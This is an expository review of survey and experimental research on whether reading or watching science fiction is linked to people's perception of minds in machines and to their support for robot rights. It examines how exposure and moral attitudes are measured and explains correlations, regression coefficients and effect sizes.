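# Does Science Fiction Change Attitudes to Robot Rights? The Survey and Experimental Evidence

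## The question and the ideas behind it

Robot rights are legal or moral protections and entitlements that a machine might hold, ranging from protection against cruelty to full legal personhood. The idea appeared in fiction well before governments considered it. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers rebel against humanity, and novels, films and television series have since portrayed many artificial characters who suffer and ask for their freedom. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, mention two official documents that discuss the idea. A 2006 paper for the British government argued that robots could gain rights within fifty years, and a 2017 European Parliament resolution suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

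Few people have met a machine like the ones in science fiction, so researchers have asked whether the stories shape what people think they owe to a real one. The first question is whether people who read or watch a lot of science fiction differ from others in whether they see minds in machines and whether they give machines moral consideration, which means giving weight to a machine's interests. The second is whether science fiction caused any such difference. A good survey can answer the first question without answering the second.

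### Why the capacity to feel matters

People can't directly observe whether a machine or another person has a mind, so they infer it. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. For example, a child who thinks her toy dog is lonely is attributing feelings to it.

The usual starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page article by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 visitors to a website. Respondents compared thirteen characters two at a time, including a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. One survey asked which character was more able to feel pain, and others covered seventeen more mental capacities. Using factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many ratings, Gray and colleagues found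 two that accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency, the capacity to think and act, included self-control, memory, planning and four others. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Kismet scored between a chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency, and roughly level with the dead woman on experience.

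Some of the surveys asked for personal judgements instead, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Answers to this question correlated strongly with experience (r = .85) and only weakly with agency (r = .26). The correlation r measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from 1 (in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). Judgements about which character deserved punishment showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of .82 for agency and .22 for experience.

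Gray and colleagues connected this to an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, whom others can wrong and whose interests count morally. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) describes a moral patient as a being towards which society has responsibilities. A chess program that loses has failed at a goal, but if it feels nothing, the loss hasn't harmed anyone.

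The correlation of .85, though, is based on average scores for thirteen characters, and averages usually correlate more strongly than individual people's answers. It shows that people are reluctant to harm the kinds of being they think can feel, but not that someone who comes to suspect a robot has feelings will then want it protected.

More recent ratings show the same general pattern. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. The participants gave ChatGPT about as much capacity for pleasure and pain as a rock. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored highest for experience among the AIs, at 17, well below an ant. Across the AI systems, perceived experience and agency both predicted moral patiency, but experience did so more than twice as strongly. Other things also seem to matter.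 *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, a 2024 survey paper, cites earlier research in which moral concern rose with a machine's human-like appearance and its verbal responses to harm. The two-part division is not settled either, since other psychologists have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions.

### Four outcomes that come apart

A headline about "attitudes to robot rights" can refer to any of four things:

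- seeing a mind in a machine, which is a belief about what the machine is
- sympathy for one robot, or empathic concern, which is a feeling about an individual
- thinking it wrong to harm robots, which is a moral judgement about a whole kind
- supporting legal rights, which is a view about policy and brings in enforcement, cost and liability

A person can cry over a robot in a film and still believe that real robots feel nothing. Someone else may want a law against beating robots while believing they have no inner life. Lima and colleagues describe one argument for this position, that society should protect social robots from cruelty so as not to encourage cruelty between humans.

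Ladak and colleagues found such a gap. Participants gave the Roomba vacuum cleaner 5 out of 100 for experience but 18 for moral patiency, a score that combined how wrong it would be to harm it with how much moral concern it deserves. Jennie got 17 and 36. Some of the difference may be ordinary disapproval of breaking things. Legal rights get even less support. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study of eleven possible rights for AIs, in which most people gave weak support to protection against cruelty and did not support the other ten.

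Believing that a particular machine feels is different from believing that a machine could one day feel. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, a 2025 report, describes a study by Ladak and Caviola in which 44 per cent of people believed AI can never have feelings, 31 per cent were unsure and 25 per cent thought it possible. The answers also changed with the framing of the question.

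### How fiction might change a mind

Cultivation is the oldest of the proposed routes. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out the theory in 1976 to describe television's effects. They argued that people who repeatedly see the same portrayals come to believe that the world resembles them. Banks (2020) applies the idea to robots in *Optimus Primed*. A person who has watched many shiny humanoids commit violence may link that look with violence in memory, and then expect trouble from a real robot that has done nothing threatening. The theory alone doesn't predict whether science fiction raises or lowers support for robot rights, because repeatedly watching robots like the Terminator should cultivate quite different beliefs from repeatedly watching robots like WALL-E.

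There is also little reason to expect a large effect. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, pooled 460 results from 66 samples and found an overall effect of .123, with higher figures for exposure to specific types of content. If this overall figure is read as a correlation, the amount of media use and the belief being measured share about 1.5 per cent of their variation. Media effects may also be shrinking. *Is time of the essence?*, a synthesis of seven media effects theories with 525,670 participants, found that effect sizes have declined over time.

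Transportation is mental and emotional absorption in a story. An absorbed viewer has little attention left for arguing with it, and so may not challenge a premise such as "this android can suffer". If transportation is what changes attitudes, depth of absorption should matter more than hours of viewing, and two people could leave the same film with different views.

Identification means adopting a character's goals and point of view while the story lasts. It matters which character the viewer identifies with, because an android trying to stay alive and the detective hunting it have opposing goals. Perspective-taking, the effort to imagine how a situation looks or feels to someone else, is similar to identification but does not need a plot, so an experimenter can ask participants to do it.

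Banks's own data offer weak evidence that what fictional robots are like matters more than how many of them people remember. She asked 410 US residents to name robot characters from memory and to rate each for goodness and for the sympathy they felt. They then watched a video of a real humanoid robot. The number of characters people recalled did not predict how they judged the real robot. People who remembered their characters as good and sympathetic were somewhat more likely to see feelings in it and to trust it, though the two sets of ratings shared only about 7 per cent of their variation. The degrees of freedom that Banks reports imply about 49 respondents in the test of quantity and about 400 in the test of sympathy, so the test of quantity could easily have missed a small effect. The link between the ratings may also arise because some people rate all robots generously, whether fictional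 or real.

### The rival explanation

All of these routes run from the fiction to the attitude, but the influence could also run the other way through self-selection, with people who are already open to machine minds choosing stories about them. *Walking in the uncanny valley*, a study of how people judge a robot as a working partner, found that attitude towards robots was closely related to exposure. The researchers interpreted this as people who like robots seeking them out. They did not test that interpretation, but it is at least as natural as the opposite one. Both could be true if people who like robots choose fiction about them and then like robots more as a result.

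A confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both exposure and attitude, would also produce a correlation. For example, curiosity about technology might draw a person to science fiction and separately make them comfortable with the idea of a robot with interests.

Survey researchers respond by putting several predictors into one statistical model and reporting a standardised coefficient, β, for each. β is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor when the other predictors in the model are held constant. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) Suppose science fiction exposure has β = .10 in a model that also contains age and gender. If two people are the same age and gender but one is a standard deviation higher in exposure, the model predicts that this person's attitude score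 will be a tenth of a standard deviation higher. If the standard deviation of attitude scores is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the difference is 0.15 points. The model adjusts only for what the survey measured, so if nobody asked about curiosity, curiosity may still explain the difference.

Random assignment deals with this much better, because it makes the groups alike on average at the start in age, curiosity, past viewing and everything else, measured or not. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, used it in four experiments on a fictional assistant named Corion. In one, they randomly assigned 123 US adults to read a description of Corion as sentient, able to sense and feel, and 133 others to read a description of Corion as lacking these capacities. The sentient description increased how much mind people saw in Corion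 by 2.14 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of that description saw more mind in Corion than about 98 per cent of the other group.

The text had a much smaller effect on moral consideration than on beliefs about mind. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations on a measure of whether fairness applies to robots and AIs, and 0.24 on a measure of how people should treat them. Part of the gap is probably because the questions about mind concerned Corion, while the moral questions concerned robots and AIs in general. Still, a text can greatly change what people believe about one machine without much changing their view of machines in general.

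The same two results show how people misread p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. The fairness measure had p = .036 and the treatment measure p = .054, so only the first counted as significant, although the two effects were almost the same size. When Pauketat and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,451 people, sentience raised both measures with p below .001 for each, though the effects were still small.

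### A thin literature

Philosophers and lawyers have written far more about robot rights than psychologists have. Harris and Anthis searched the literature in August and September 2020 and found 294 relevant items on the moral consideration of artificial entities. The lead author came from philosophy or ethics in 82 of them, from law in 49 and from psychology in 20. They described the relevant empirical data as limited, and only a small part of that empirical work also measures exposure to science fiction.

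The most recent overview of science fiction's influence is a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction") (Pintér, 2026). Pintér concludes that science fiction gives lay people a shared frame of reference for thinking about robots and AI, but that its effect on them is complex and depends strongly on context. For example, in a US survey included in the review (Brewer and colleagues, 2022), science fiction viewing alone did not predict support for AI. Among science fiction fans, those who followed technology news were more supportive, while those who often talked about technology with other people were less supportive. In British focus groups from 2008, participants often brought up science fiction, but many did so ironically or as a metaphor, which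 suggests that audiences do not simply accept whatever they see.

Pintér also reports that little of this research can establish cause. He finds few experiments and no studies that follow the same people over a long period. In one study he describes, 128 engineering students answered questions after watching films and reading an article, and 77.3 per cent expected mechanisation to transform the world fundamentally by 2030. Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand, so the films may have had no effect on that figure.

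None of the ten or so studies of lay audiences in his review measured attitudes to robot rights or moral consideration as an outcome. They mostly looked at fear of robots, support for AI development and opposition to autonomous weapons. Research on moral consideration consists mainly of surveys that measure exposure and attitudes at a single moment, and a few experiments. In the experiments, people read or watch something about a robot, sometimes one being mistreated, and then answer questions about it.

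## How exposure and attitudes are measured

Surveys rely on people's own reports of how much science fiction they read and watch, and researchers ask about this in quite different ways. Their questions about robots vary even more. Whether a survey finds more support for robot rights among people who read and watch more science fiction depends partly on which questions the researchers chose.

### How much people read and watch

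The oldest measure comes from a postal survey of medical ethicists and environmental activists in the United States. Hughes (1995), in *Aliens, Technology and Freedom*, reported the answers of 278 people who returned it between September and December 1992. He chose these groups because he expected them to have thought-out views on the value of different kinds of life. Two questions measured science fiction exposure:

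- how often the person read science fiction novels or saw science fiction films (never or rarely, sometimes, often)
- whether the person watched *Star Trek: The Next Generation* on television (yes or no)

The answers correlated at .60, and Hughes added them together. If "never or rarely" counts as 0, "sometimes" as 1 and "often" as 2, and watching *Star Trek* adds a point, the totals run from 0 to 3. These totals give his four groups: None (85 people), Low (82), Moderate (49) and High (61).

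The scale covers both books and films, which many later measures don't, but it doesn't record how many hours people spend on science fiction or whether the stories include robots. A person who reads science fiction every night but dislikes *Star Trek* can score no higher than Moderate. The second question is also about a single programme with a particular slant. Hughes notes that in one episode the android Data successfully defends his claim to "human rights" before a military tribunal. A High score therefore means, in part, that someone watched a series sympathetic to machine rights, which makes the scale better suited to studying that kind of story than the genre as a whole.

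A national online survey of 1,015 US adults in February 2024 measured how often people watched science fiction separately from how absorbed they were in it, also called transportation. The survey asked about support for mind uploading and for making other planets habitable. It didn't ask about robot rights, but its measures would suit a study that did. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction films or television, from less than a few times a month (scored 0) to nearly every day (3). Those who watched at least a few times a month then rated how mentally and how emotionally immersed they felt, again from 0 to 3. The survey also asked about total viewing of television and films, and how closely people followed science and technology news, so a researcher can check whether science fiction matters beyond screen time in general.

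The immersion score is flawed because anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month got a 0 without being asked how immersed they felt. Someone who sees two films a year and is absorbed by both gets the same score as someone who sees two and finds them dull. The immersion score therefore partly reflects how often people watch, which the viewing score already measures. Neither score takes account of reading science fiction books.

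### Being a fan

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, measured sci-fi fan identity instead. They recruited 300 people in the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 283 after an attention check. Participants rated four statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. The four answers agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of .91. (Alpha rises towards 1 as the answers to a scale's items become more consistent with one another.)

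The scale is based on social identity theory, which holds that people draw self-esteem and a sense of belonging from the groups they consider themselves part of. A fan may know other fans, argue about the books and care what happens to the genre without watching much science fiction in any given month.

Pauketat and Anthis expected fans to show more moral consideration because science fiction contains stories about AI. That reasoning depends on exposure, which none of the four items is meant to measure. The wording also makes it hard to tell non-fans with little exposure from those with a lot. Someone who has never read a science fiction novel will disagree that they are glad to be a fan, and so will someone who watches the genre every evening without considering it part of who they are.

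### Stories, news and devices in one score

The AIMS survey, a series run by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, measures exposure more broadly. Its first wave questioned 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). One item measured how often people read or watch material about robots or AI. It listed stories, films, television shows and comics alongside news, product descriptions, blogs and academic papers, so the answers don't show how much of that material was fiction.

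The published score is broader still, because Pauketat and colleagues averaged that item with another on how often people interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them. They labelled the result "exposure to robot or AI narratives", although half of it has nothing to do with narratives. *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, uses the same two items, which correlated at .57, but labels them "exposure to AI". Pauketat and Anthis used a similar pair as a control variable in their study of fan identity and called it "frequency of interaction". Because the labels differ, a reader could easily take these for three different measures.

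The AIMS score measures how much AI there is in someone's life reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of exposure to fiction, and changes in it over time are hard to interpret. The Sentience Institute found that people reported more exposure to AI narratives in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so news and chatbots may explain more of the rise than films do.

AIMS also has a rare question about footage of robot abuse. Respondents ticked their experiences from a list, and 11 per cent in 2021 and 13 per cent in 2023 said they had seen a recording of people physically attacking a robot. Their answers don't show what the recording was, how long ago they saw it or whether it upset them.

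### Two invented respondents

Suppose Ruth has loved science fiction since she was twelve but now sees about two films a year. When she watches one, she is absorbed in it. She uses an AI assistant at work every day. Colin doesn't consider himself a science fiction fan and never uses AI devices. His flatmate puts on a series about androids every evening and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* at weekends, and Colin watches without paying much attention.

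| Measure | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Fan identity (1 to 7) | answers 7, 7, 6, 6: score 6.5 | answers 2, 1, 2, 1: score 1.5 |
| Hughes's scale (0 to 3) | 0 + 0 = 0, None | 2 + 1 = 3, High |
| Viewing, 2024 survey (0 to 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Immersion, 2024 survey (0 to 3) | 0, because she skips the questions | answers 1, 1: score 1 |
| AIMS reading and watching item (0 to 5) | 1 | 5 |
| AIMS two-item average (0 to 5) | (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 | (5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |

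Ruth scores much higher than Colin on fan identity but much lower on viewing. Colin scores higher on immersion, although Ruth is the one who gets absorbed. He also scores higher on the AIMS item, but Ruth scores higher when that item is averaged with device use.

If Ruth supports robot rights and Colin doesn't, a researcher studying people like them would find that science fiction is associated with more support for robot rights using the fan scale, and with less support using Hughes's scale. The results would conflict less in real samples, since fans presumably watch more science fiction than other people. But Pauketat and Anthis did not ask how much science fiction their participants consumed, so their data can't show how closely being a fan is related to consumption.

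### What the attitude questions ask

Hughes measured support for machine rights with one item. Respondents said how far they agreed that "a computer that thinks like a human being" and is no threat to people "should be granted human rights". The four possible answers did not include a neutral one.

The wording requires respondents to assume two heavily disputed points, that the computer really thinks and that it is harmless. It mentions thinking but not feeling, although people tend to associate moral patients with the capacity to feel. The only choices are human rights or no rights, so someone who would ban cruelty to such a computer but wouldn't give it a vote has to either overstate or understate their view.

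Small choices like these can change the results a great deal. Harris and Anthis found five papers that asked whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in future, and agreement ranged from 9.4 to 70 per cent. The samples differed as well as the questions, from students to members of the World Transhumanist Association, so it is unclear how much of the spread is due to wording.

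Pauketat and Anthis used a whole battery of outcomes:

| Outcome | Questions and range | Average | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, AIs of 2021 | 6, from 0 to 100 | 36.38 | more mind |
| Mind perception, future AIs | 6, from 0 to 100 | 54.76 | more mind |
| Value of feelings, AIs of 2021 | 1, from 1 to 7 | 1.92 | closer to the worth of human feelings |
| Value of feelings, future AIs | 1, from 1 to 7 | 3.15 | closer to the worth of human feelings |
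| Moral expansiveness | 12, total from 0 to 36 | 17.29 | a wider moral circle |
| Scope of justice | 3, from 1 to 7 | 5.00 | AIs left out of fairness |
| Rights activism | 3, from 1 to 7 | 2.67 | more willingness to campaign |
| Policy support | 6, from 1 to 5 | 2.50 | more support for protective policies |
| Donation | $0 to $2 | $0.29 | more money given |

Three of the six questions about mind concern thought (thinking analytically, being rational, self-control) and three concern emotion. A person who believes robots think very well but feel nothing can therefore get the same average as a person who believes they have some capacity for both.

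Pauketat and Anthis reverse-scored the scope of justice measure, so higher scores mean less support for including AIs. For example, strong agreement with "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" is scored as 1 instead of 7. The average score of 5.00 therefore corresponds to 3.00 on the original scale, or mild disagreement with the statements. A negative coefficient for this outcome means that the predictor is associated with more support for including AIs.

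In the moral expansiveness measure, people place twelve entities in an inner circle of concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0). Ten are people, animals, a tree and a coral reef. Someone could leave out the other two, robots and AIs, and still score 30 out of 36, so the total reflects how generous a person is in general more than their attitude to machines.

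The activism scale began with six items, including "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI". Three of them, such as signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots, were meant to measure opposition to robot rights. Pauketat and Anthis dropped these three because people who agreed with them didn't tend to disagree with the others. They suspect that mixing the two kinds of item confused people. Someone can also consistently want to protect robots and people from each other, in which case support and opposition are not two ends of one scale.

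The policy items come from earlier work by Lima and colleagues and include a ban on cruel treatment of fully autonomous robots. Like the activism items, they cost the respondent nothing. The donation measured real behaviour, since participants could keep a $2 bonus or give any part of it to one of five organisations. On average they gave 29 cents. But no organisation on the list was devoted to robots, and the two that received donations most often were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, so the measure mostly captured behaviour towards animals.

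*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola that tested attitudes to AI more directly. Participants, who did not think the AI was sentient, could earn more money by harming it, and they did so in about 1.8 of 3 rounds on average. Some of those who held back called harming it "just wrong", and others said it would reflect badly on their character. So even a choice to give up money rather than harm an AI may partly measure how people want to see themselves.

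AIMS differs again in that most of its moral questions are about *sentient* robots and AIs, which it defines as those able to have positive and negative experiences. Respondents can agree that such beings deserve respect without thinking that they exist or ever will. They could also choose "No opinion", and about 17 per cent did so on a typical item about how to treat sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues left those people out when calculating percentages but gave them the middle score of 4 when building scales. Among those with an opinion, 48.25 per cent agreed that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle. If 17 per cent had no opinion on that item, about 40 per cent of all respondents agreed.

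### Several attitudes, not one

Pauketat and Anthis also tested whether their outcomes reflect a single underlying attitude. They ran an exploratory factor analysis on 38 individual answers, leaving out the donation, and compared solutions with one to six factors. One factor fitted badly. A standard index of misfit, the RMSEA, fell from .139 with one factor to .069 with six, where lower is better. These were the six:

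- practical consideration, which combined scope of justice, activism, policy support and the value of future AIs' feelings
- comfortable expansion, meaning concern for neighbours, refugees, chimpanzees and other familiar beings
- novel expansion, meaning concern for apple trees, robots and AIs
- emotion in the AIs of 2021
- emotion in future AIs
- thinking, in the AIs of 2021 and future AIs together

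Pauketat and Anthis group these into three broader dimensions: mind perception, psychological expansion (how wide a person's moral circle is) and practical consideration (fairness, rights and policy).

Part of this pattern may come from the format of the questions, because people tend to give similar answers to questions in the same format. All the items in the two expansion factors came from the circles task, and most of those in practical consideration asked how far people agreed with a statement. The analysis was also exploratory and used only 283 people, so another sample could produce a different number of factors.

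The simple correlations show a similar pattern. Policy support correlated at .77 with activism and at −.81 with scope of justice, where the minus sign comes from the reversed scoring, so measuring one of these more or less measures the others. Policy support correlated less strongly with mind perception for future AIs (.60), and moral expansiveness had almost no relation to mind perception for the AIs of 2021 (.08). The donation was barely related to anything, correlating at .13 with policy support and .10 with activism. Science fiction may therefore predict one of these outcomes but not another.

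Participants' answers about thinking formed one factor across the AIs of 2021 and those of the future, but their answers about emotion formed two, one for each period. If a survey asks whether robots have feelings without saying which robots, respondents have to choose for themselves, and science fiction fans may well choose different ones from other people. Even "current AIs" refers to different machines each year. Mind perception and moral concern both rose significantly between the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS, according to the Sentience Institute.

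### Which right, and for what kind of robot

Support for "robot rights" also depends on which right is in question. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people to rate twenty rights on a seven-point scale from opposing to favouring. The online samples came from the US (200 people, April 2020), the European Union (97, May 2021) and Asia (142, May 2021). Most of the rights were adapted from human rights agreements. The right to food became access to energy, health became updates and maintenance, and education became developing new capabilities.

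The answers formed two groups, though one of the 20 rights, the pursuit of happiness, fitted neither clearly. Six rights, including energy, updates, a fair trial and freedom from abuse, averaged 5.02, on the favourable side of the midpoint of 4. Thirteen others, which De Graaf and colleagues call sociopolitical, averaged 3.47, including voting, owning property, fair wages and not being permanently shut down. Someone who favours protecting robots from abuse may therefore oppose protecting them from permanent shutdown.

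The higher average is weaker evidence of moral concern than it looks because, as De Graaf and colleagues point out, participants may have read some of these rights as operating requirements. A phone needs charging, for example, but few people would say it has a right to be charged. Participants may have supported even freedom from abuse because abusing a robot damages somebody's property.

De Graaf and colleagues also asked participants what they expected robots to be capable of, and which capacities would be good reasons for granting robots rights. Participants found reasons to do with feeling and conscience more convincing (an average of 4.62 out of 7) than reasons to do with cognition, such as language and learning (3.73). But they mostly doubted that robots would ever have emotions. Expectations averaged 2.67 for emotion, 4.02 for cognition and 5.77 for interacting with the world.

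Support for robot rights was also higher among people who expected robots to have greater mental capacities. De Graaf and colleagues sorted participants into three clusters. In the cluster most supportive of rights (99 people), support for sociopolitical rights averaged 5.31 and expected emotion averaged 3.97. In the least supportive cluster (93 people), the averages were 1.84 and 1.65. In the middle cluster (245 people), expected emotion was the only significant predictor of support for sociopolitical rights (β = .44), while expected cognition was the strongest predictor in the other two. These differences between clusters call for some caution because the sorting used participants' answers about rights, which narrows the range of those answers within each cluster.

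De Graaf and colleagues did not measure science fiction exposure, but their results can help researchers choose questions for a study that does. Fiction could raise support for robot rights by leading people to expect that robots will feel. Hughes's question has everyone assume a thinking computer, and most AIMS questions have them assume a sentient AI. Such questions would miss much of that effect, because fans and non-fans would answer on the same assumption. A question about robots in general could detect it, but the researcher would also need to ask what kind of robot each person had in mind.

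## What the surveys found

Three American surveys measured science fiction separately from other kinds of exposure. In all three, people who consumed more of it or called themselves fans were more supportive of rights or fair treatment for machines. The associations were moderate at most, and they were weak or absent for other beings, such as fetuses and refugees. Several larger national surveys used the broader measure of exposure to AI narratives and found associations in the same direction.

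### Rights and fairness for machines

Hughes found the largest association, in an unusual group of people. He took names from national mailing lists of activists and organisations. Of the 238 environmentalists he wrote to, 133 replied, including staff of animal rights, organic farming and population control groups. Of the 239 people involved in medical ethics, 145 replied. About half of them had doctorates in philosophy or related subjects, and the rest included about 20 physicians and a handful of priests and nuns. (Hughes gives this second response rate as 71 per cent, but 145 out of 239 is 61 per cent.)

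In this sample, science fiction consumption correlated at .41 with support for giving human rights to a harmless computer that thinks like a person. That was the highest of the eight correlations Hughes reported between science fiction consumption and attitudes, and the next highest was .26, with enthusiasm for technology. About 250 people answered both questions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about .30 to .51, and even .30 would be a clear association.

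The heaviest consumers also differed from the others in age. They were 37 on average, compared with 47 for people who consumed no science fiction. Seventy per cent of them were men, compared with 49 per cent, though Hughes reports the gender difference as not significant. He therefore tested models that included age, gender, sample group and related attitudes, and kept the one that fitted best. For machine rights, that model had four predictors:

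| Predictor | β |
|---|---|
| Science fiction consumption | .30 |
| Enthusiasm for technology | .22 |
| Social libertarianism | .18 |
| Age | −.18 |

Social libertarianism here means being less religiously Christian and supporting drug legalisation and gay people's use of reproductive technologies. Together the four predictors explained 32 per cent of the variation in support for machine rights, and science fiction was the strongest.

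Based on the sizes of Hughes's four consumption groups, his scale has a standard deviation of about 1.1 steps, so the None and High groups are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. With a β of .30, the model would predict a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations in support for machine rights between two people of the same age and with the same views on technology and social freedom, if one was in the High group and the other in the None group.

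The association may well be smaller among the general public. Activists and ethicists hold more consistent opinions than most people, which produces higher correlations. The *Star Trek* question may also have raised the figure. Hughes warned that his respondents might read and watch different kinds of science fiction from other Americans and respond to it differently.

Pauketat and Anthis found something similar about thirty years later, using a measure of sci-fi fan identity. Their participants were 34 years old on average, 60 per cent were women, and as a group they leaned liberal. The researchers had publicly registered their prediction about fans before collecting the data. Each extra point on the seven-point fan scale went with a score 0.38 points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.50; β = −.36) on the scope of justice measure, where a high score means leaving AIs out of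 considerations of fairness.

Pauketat and Anthis also list fan identity among the four most consistent predictors of willingness to campaign for AI rights and support for protective policies. The other three are techno-animism (the belief that technological objects can have something like a spirit), positive emotions towards AIs, and substratism (prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material).

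Pauketat and Anthis tested 16 psychological predictors against nine outcomes, giving 144 coefficients. About seven of these would be significant by chance even if no predictor were related to any outcome. The association between fan identity and fairness remained significant after they corrected for this.

Pauketat and Anthis added their predictors to the model in six steps and reported each coefficient from the step at which the predictor first entered. Fan identity entered at the third step, so its β of −.36 controls for demographics, political views, diet, how often people used AI devices or read and watched material about AI, and a few general habits of mind. It does not control for techno-animism, substratism or feelings about AIs, which entered later. The full model explained 70 per cent of the variation in the fairness scores, compared with 24 per cent at the third step. Fan identity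 probably overlaps with some of the later predictors, in which case its coefficient would be closer to zero in the full model.

There is a good argument for stopping at the third step, though, because one of the items measuring substratism, "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", is very close to the outcome. Holding answers to that item constant leaves little disagreement about fairness to AIs for anything else to explain. Hughes's β of .30 comes from a model that did include attitudes to technology, so the two coefficients can't be compared directly, even though they look alike.

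A national survey found a correlation in the same direction. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 as a supplement to the main AIMS survey. They measured fan identity with the single statement "I am a sci-fi fan". People who agreed more strongly were more likely to support a "bill of rights" protecting the well-being of sentient AIs, and they showed more concern for how people treat AIs. Both are simple correlations that don't control for other variables. The science fiction questions came after the AI questions, so they can't have influenced the answers about AI, although the reverse is possible.

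The result on treatment is the more informative of the two. The supplement dropped the word "sentient" from those questions, so fans and non-fans may have assumed different things about AIs. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) compared the answers from the two 2023 surveys and found that the word made a considerable difference. Of those with an opinion, 37.7 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AIs and 26.8 per cent supported them for AIs in general. The gap was 15.7 percentage points for the statement that torturing them is wrong.

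Overall, 39.4 per cent of respondents supported the bill of rights. The positive correlation with fan identity means that support was higher among fans than among other people, not that most fans want such a bill.

### Minds in present and future machines

Fan identity also predicted how much mind people expected future AIs to have (β = .30). Each extra point on the fan scale was associated with 4.3 more points on the 100-point measure (confidence interval 2.6 to 6.0). As with fairness, the coefficient comes from the third step of the model and remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

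The association may be weaker for machines that already exist. Pauketat and Anthis list the outcomes that fan identity and the other three leading predictors predicted best. The list includes judgments about the minds of future AIs and the value of their feelings, but not the matching measures for the AIs of 2021. This would make sense if science fiction fans saw current machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, much as everyone else does but expected more of future ones. The score for AI minds combines feeling and thinking, so it doesn't show whether fans expect future AIs to feel more, to think better, or both.

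Pauketat and colleagues pooled the main 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey (2,401 respondents) and found that people with more exposure to AI narratives tended to perceive more mind in the AIs of the time (a correlation of .40). Exposure correlated about as strongly with techno-animism (.39) and with the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as intentions, to machines (.41).

Those correlations are close in size to the one Hughes found, but the AIMS score includes news and device use as well as fiction. Someone who regularly talks to a voice assistant might see more mind in machines because the assistant answers questions sensibly, not because of any fiction.

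Pauketat and Anthis's smaller study had a similar mixed score for device use and exposure to material about AI, which allows a rough comparison with fan identity in the same people. With only demographics held constant, the mixed score had β = .19 for attributing mind to future AIs and −.19 for leaving AIs out of considerations of fairness. Fan identity had β = .30 and −.36 with the mixed score in the model. Being a fan was therefore associated with more favourable attitudes to AIs separately from device use and exposure to material about AI.

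### Animals, fetuses and other people

Hughes built his study around the idea that if science fiction teaches that minds matter more than bodies, its effects should extend well beyond robots. He argued that since the 1960s the genre had increasingly treated aliens, androids and intelligent computers as possible citizens, based on their ability to think rather than their resemblance to humans. He predicted that science fiction consumers would also be more supportive of abortion rights and animal rights, especially for more intelligent animals. He also expected them to value the lives of people with physical disabilities more than those of people with cognitive disabilities.

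To test the prediction about disability, Hughes asked whether parents and a paediatrician should be allowed to stop treatment that might keep a week-old baby alive. In some cases the baby had a normal brain and severe physical deformities, and in others an able body and severe brain damage. He asked similar questions about a 70-year-old in a coma. From the answers he calculated how much each respondent favoured people with physical disabilities over people with cognitive ones.

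| Attitude | Correlation with science fiction consumption |
|---|---|
| Rights for a thinking computer | .41 |
| Animal rights | .14 |
| Abortion rights | .04 |
| Favouring physical over cognitive disability | −.06 |

The last two correlations are not significantly different from zero. With about 250 respondents, a correlation stronger than about .2 in either direction is unlikely, although the survey could have missed a very weak one. Hughes concluded that science fiction consumers were more willing to extend rights to thinking nonhumans than to withdraw protection from humans with less ability to think. He called this an optimistic finding, given how often futurism and eugenics had gone together before the Second World War. A less flattering reading is that these consumers had no general principle about minds and simply liked the idea of intelligent machines.

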